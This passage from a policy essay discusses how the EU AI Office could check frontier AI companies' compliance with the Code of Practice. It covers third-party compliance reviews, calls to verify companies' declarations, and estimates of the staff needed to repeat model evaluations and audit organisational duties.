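A third-party compliance review is meant to fix this by giving an independent reviewer access inside the company to check whether it follows its own framework. In the 2025 paper *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Aidan Homewood and colleagues describe options ranging from a small review of selected commitments to a comprehensive one. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but they also list drawbacks. Reviewers could leak secrets, the work takes money and staff time, and a bad result damages the company's reputation. There is little evidence yet about how much reviews change what AI companies do. Anthropic's yearly outside review of its procedures is one of the few examples in the industry.

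A review of this kind would give the Office much of the information an inspection would, because the reviewer could interview evaluators, read minutes and check the computing logs. But the company usually chooses and pays the reviewer, who will want the job again next year. A reviewer who asks only whether the company kept its promises will also pass a company that promised very little.

The Code partly addresses the first weakness by letting outside evaluators report on their working conditions directly to the AI Office. Signatories could also let compliance reviewers send their findings to the company and the Office on the same day. For the second, the Office has to judge the framework itself, and no reviewer can do that for it. The Commission does not seem able to order a compliance review, since its experts under Article 92 evaluate models. But it can demand any existing review, and a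 company under investigation could offer a binding commitment to undergo one.

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results. They are right about the problem, which is worse for the organisational duties than for the model tests the letter mentions, because the Office can at least repeat a test.

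### Whether the Office has enough people

Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe. If the Code's drafters were right to expect 5 to 15 providers with systemic risk, the office had about three to eight safety staff per provider. X alone has 150 people working on systemic risk.

Under the Code, the Office needs those people to read Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, support smaller signatories, issue guidance and review the Code itself. If 15 providers each released a major model every 110 days, about 50 Model Reports would arrive each year. If the Office repeated four evaluations for each model, and each evaluation took three people 20 business days, it would need 240 person-days per model. At 220 working days a year each, 40 people could cover 36 models a year if they did nothing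 else.

So the Office has to choose, though it has some help. The Scientific Panel can supply experts, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission. In the summer of 2026 the Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser on matters including testing. But the Omnibus gave the Office many AI systems to supervise as well. Christoph calls the Office significantly under-resourced and cites a report by Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the 40 safety staff are a fair measure of that capacity today, this would mean quadrupling it in about four years. Pour Demain campaigns for strong enforcement, but its figure does not seem extravagant given the arithmetic above.

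Checking whether providers meet their organisational duties takes fewer people than testing models. One experienced auditor could read the papers for three of X's release decisions in a week. Auditors and organisational psychologists are also easier to hire than people who can run a frontier cyber evaluation, because the companies the Office supervises compete with it on salary for those evaluators. A team of six, each responsible for two or three providers, could examine every signatory's decisions, resources and reporting channels once a year. The Office has not said whether any of its staff do this now.
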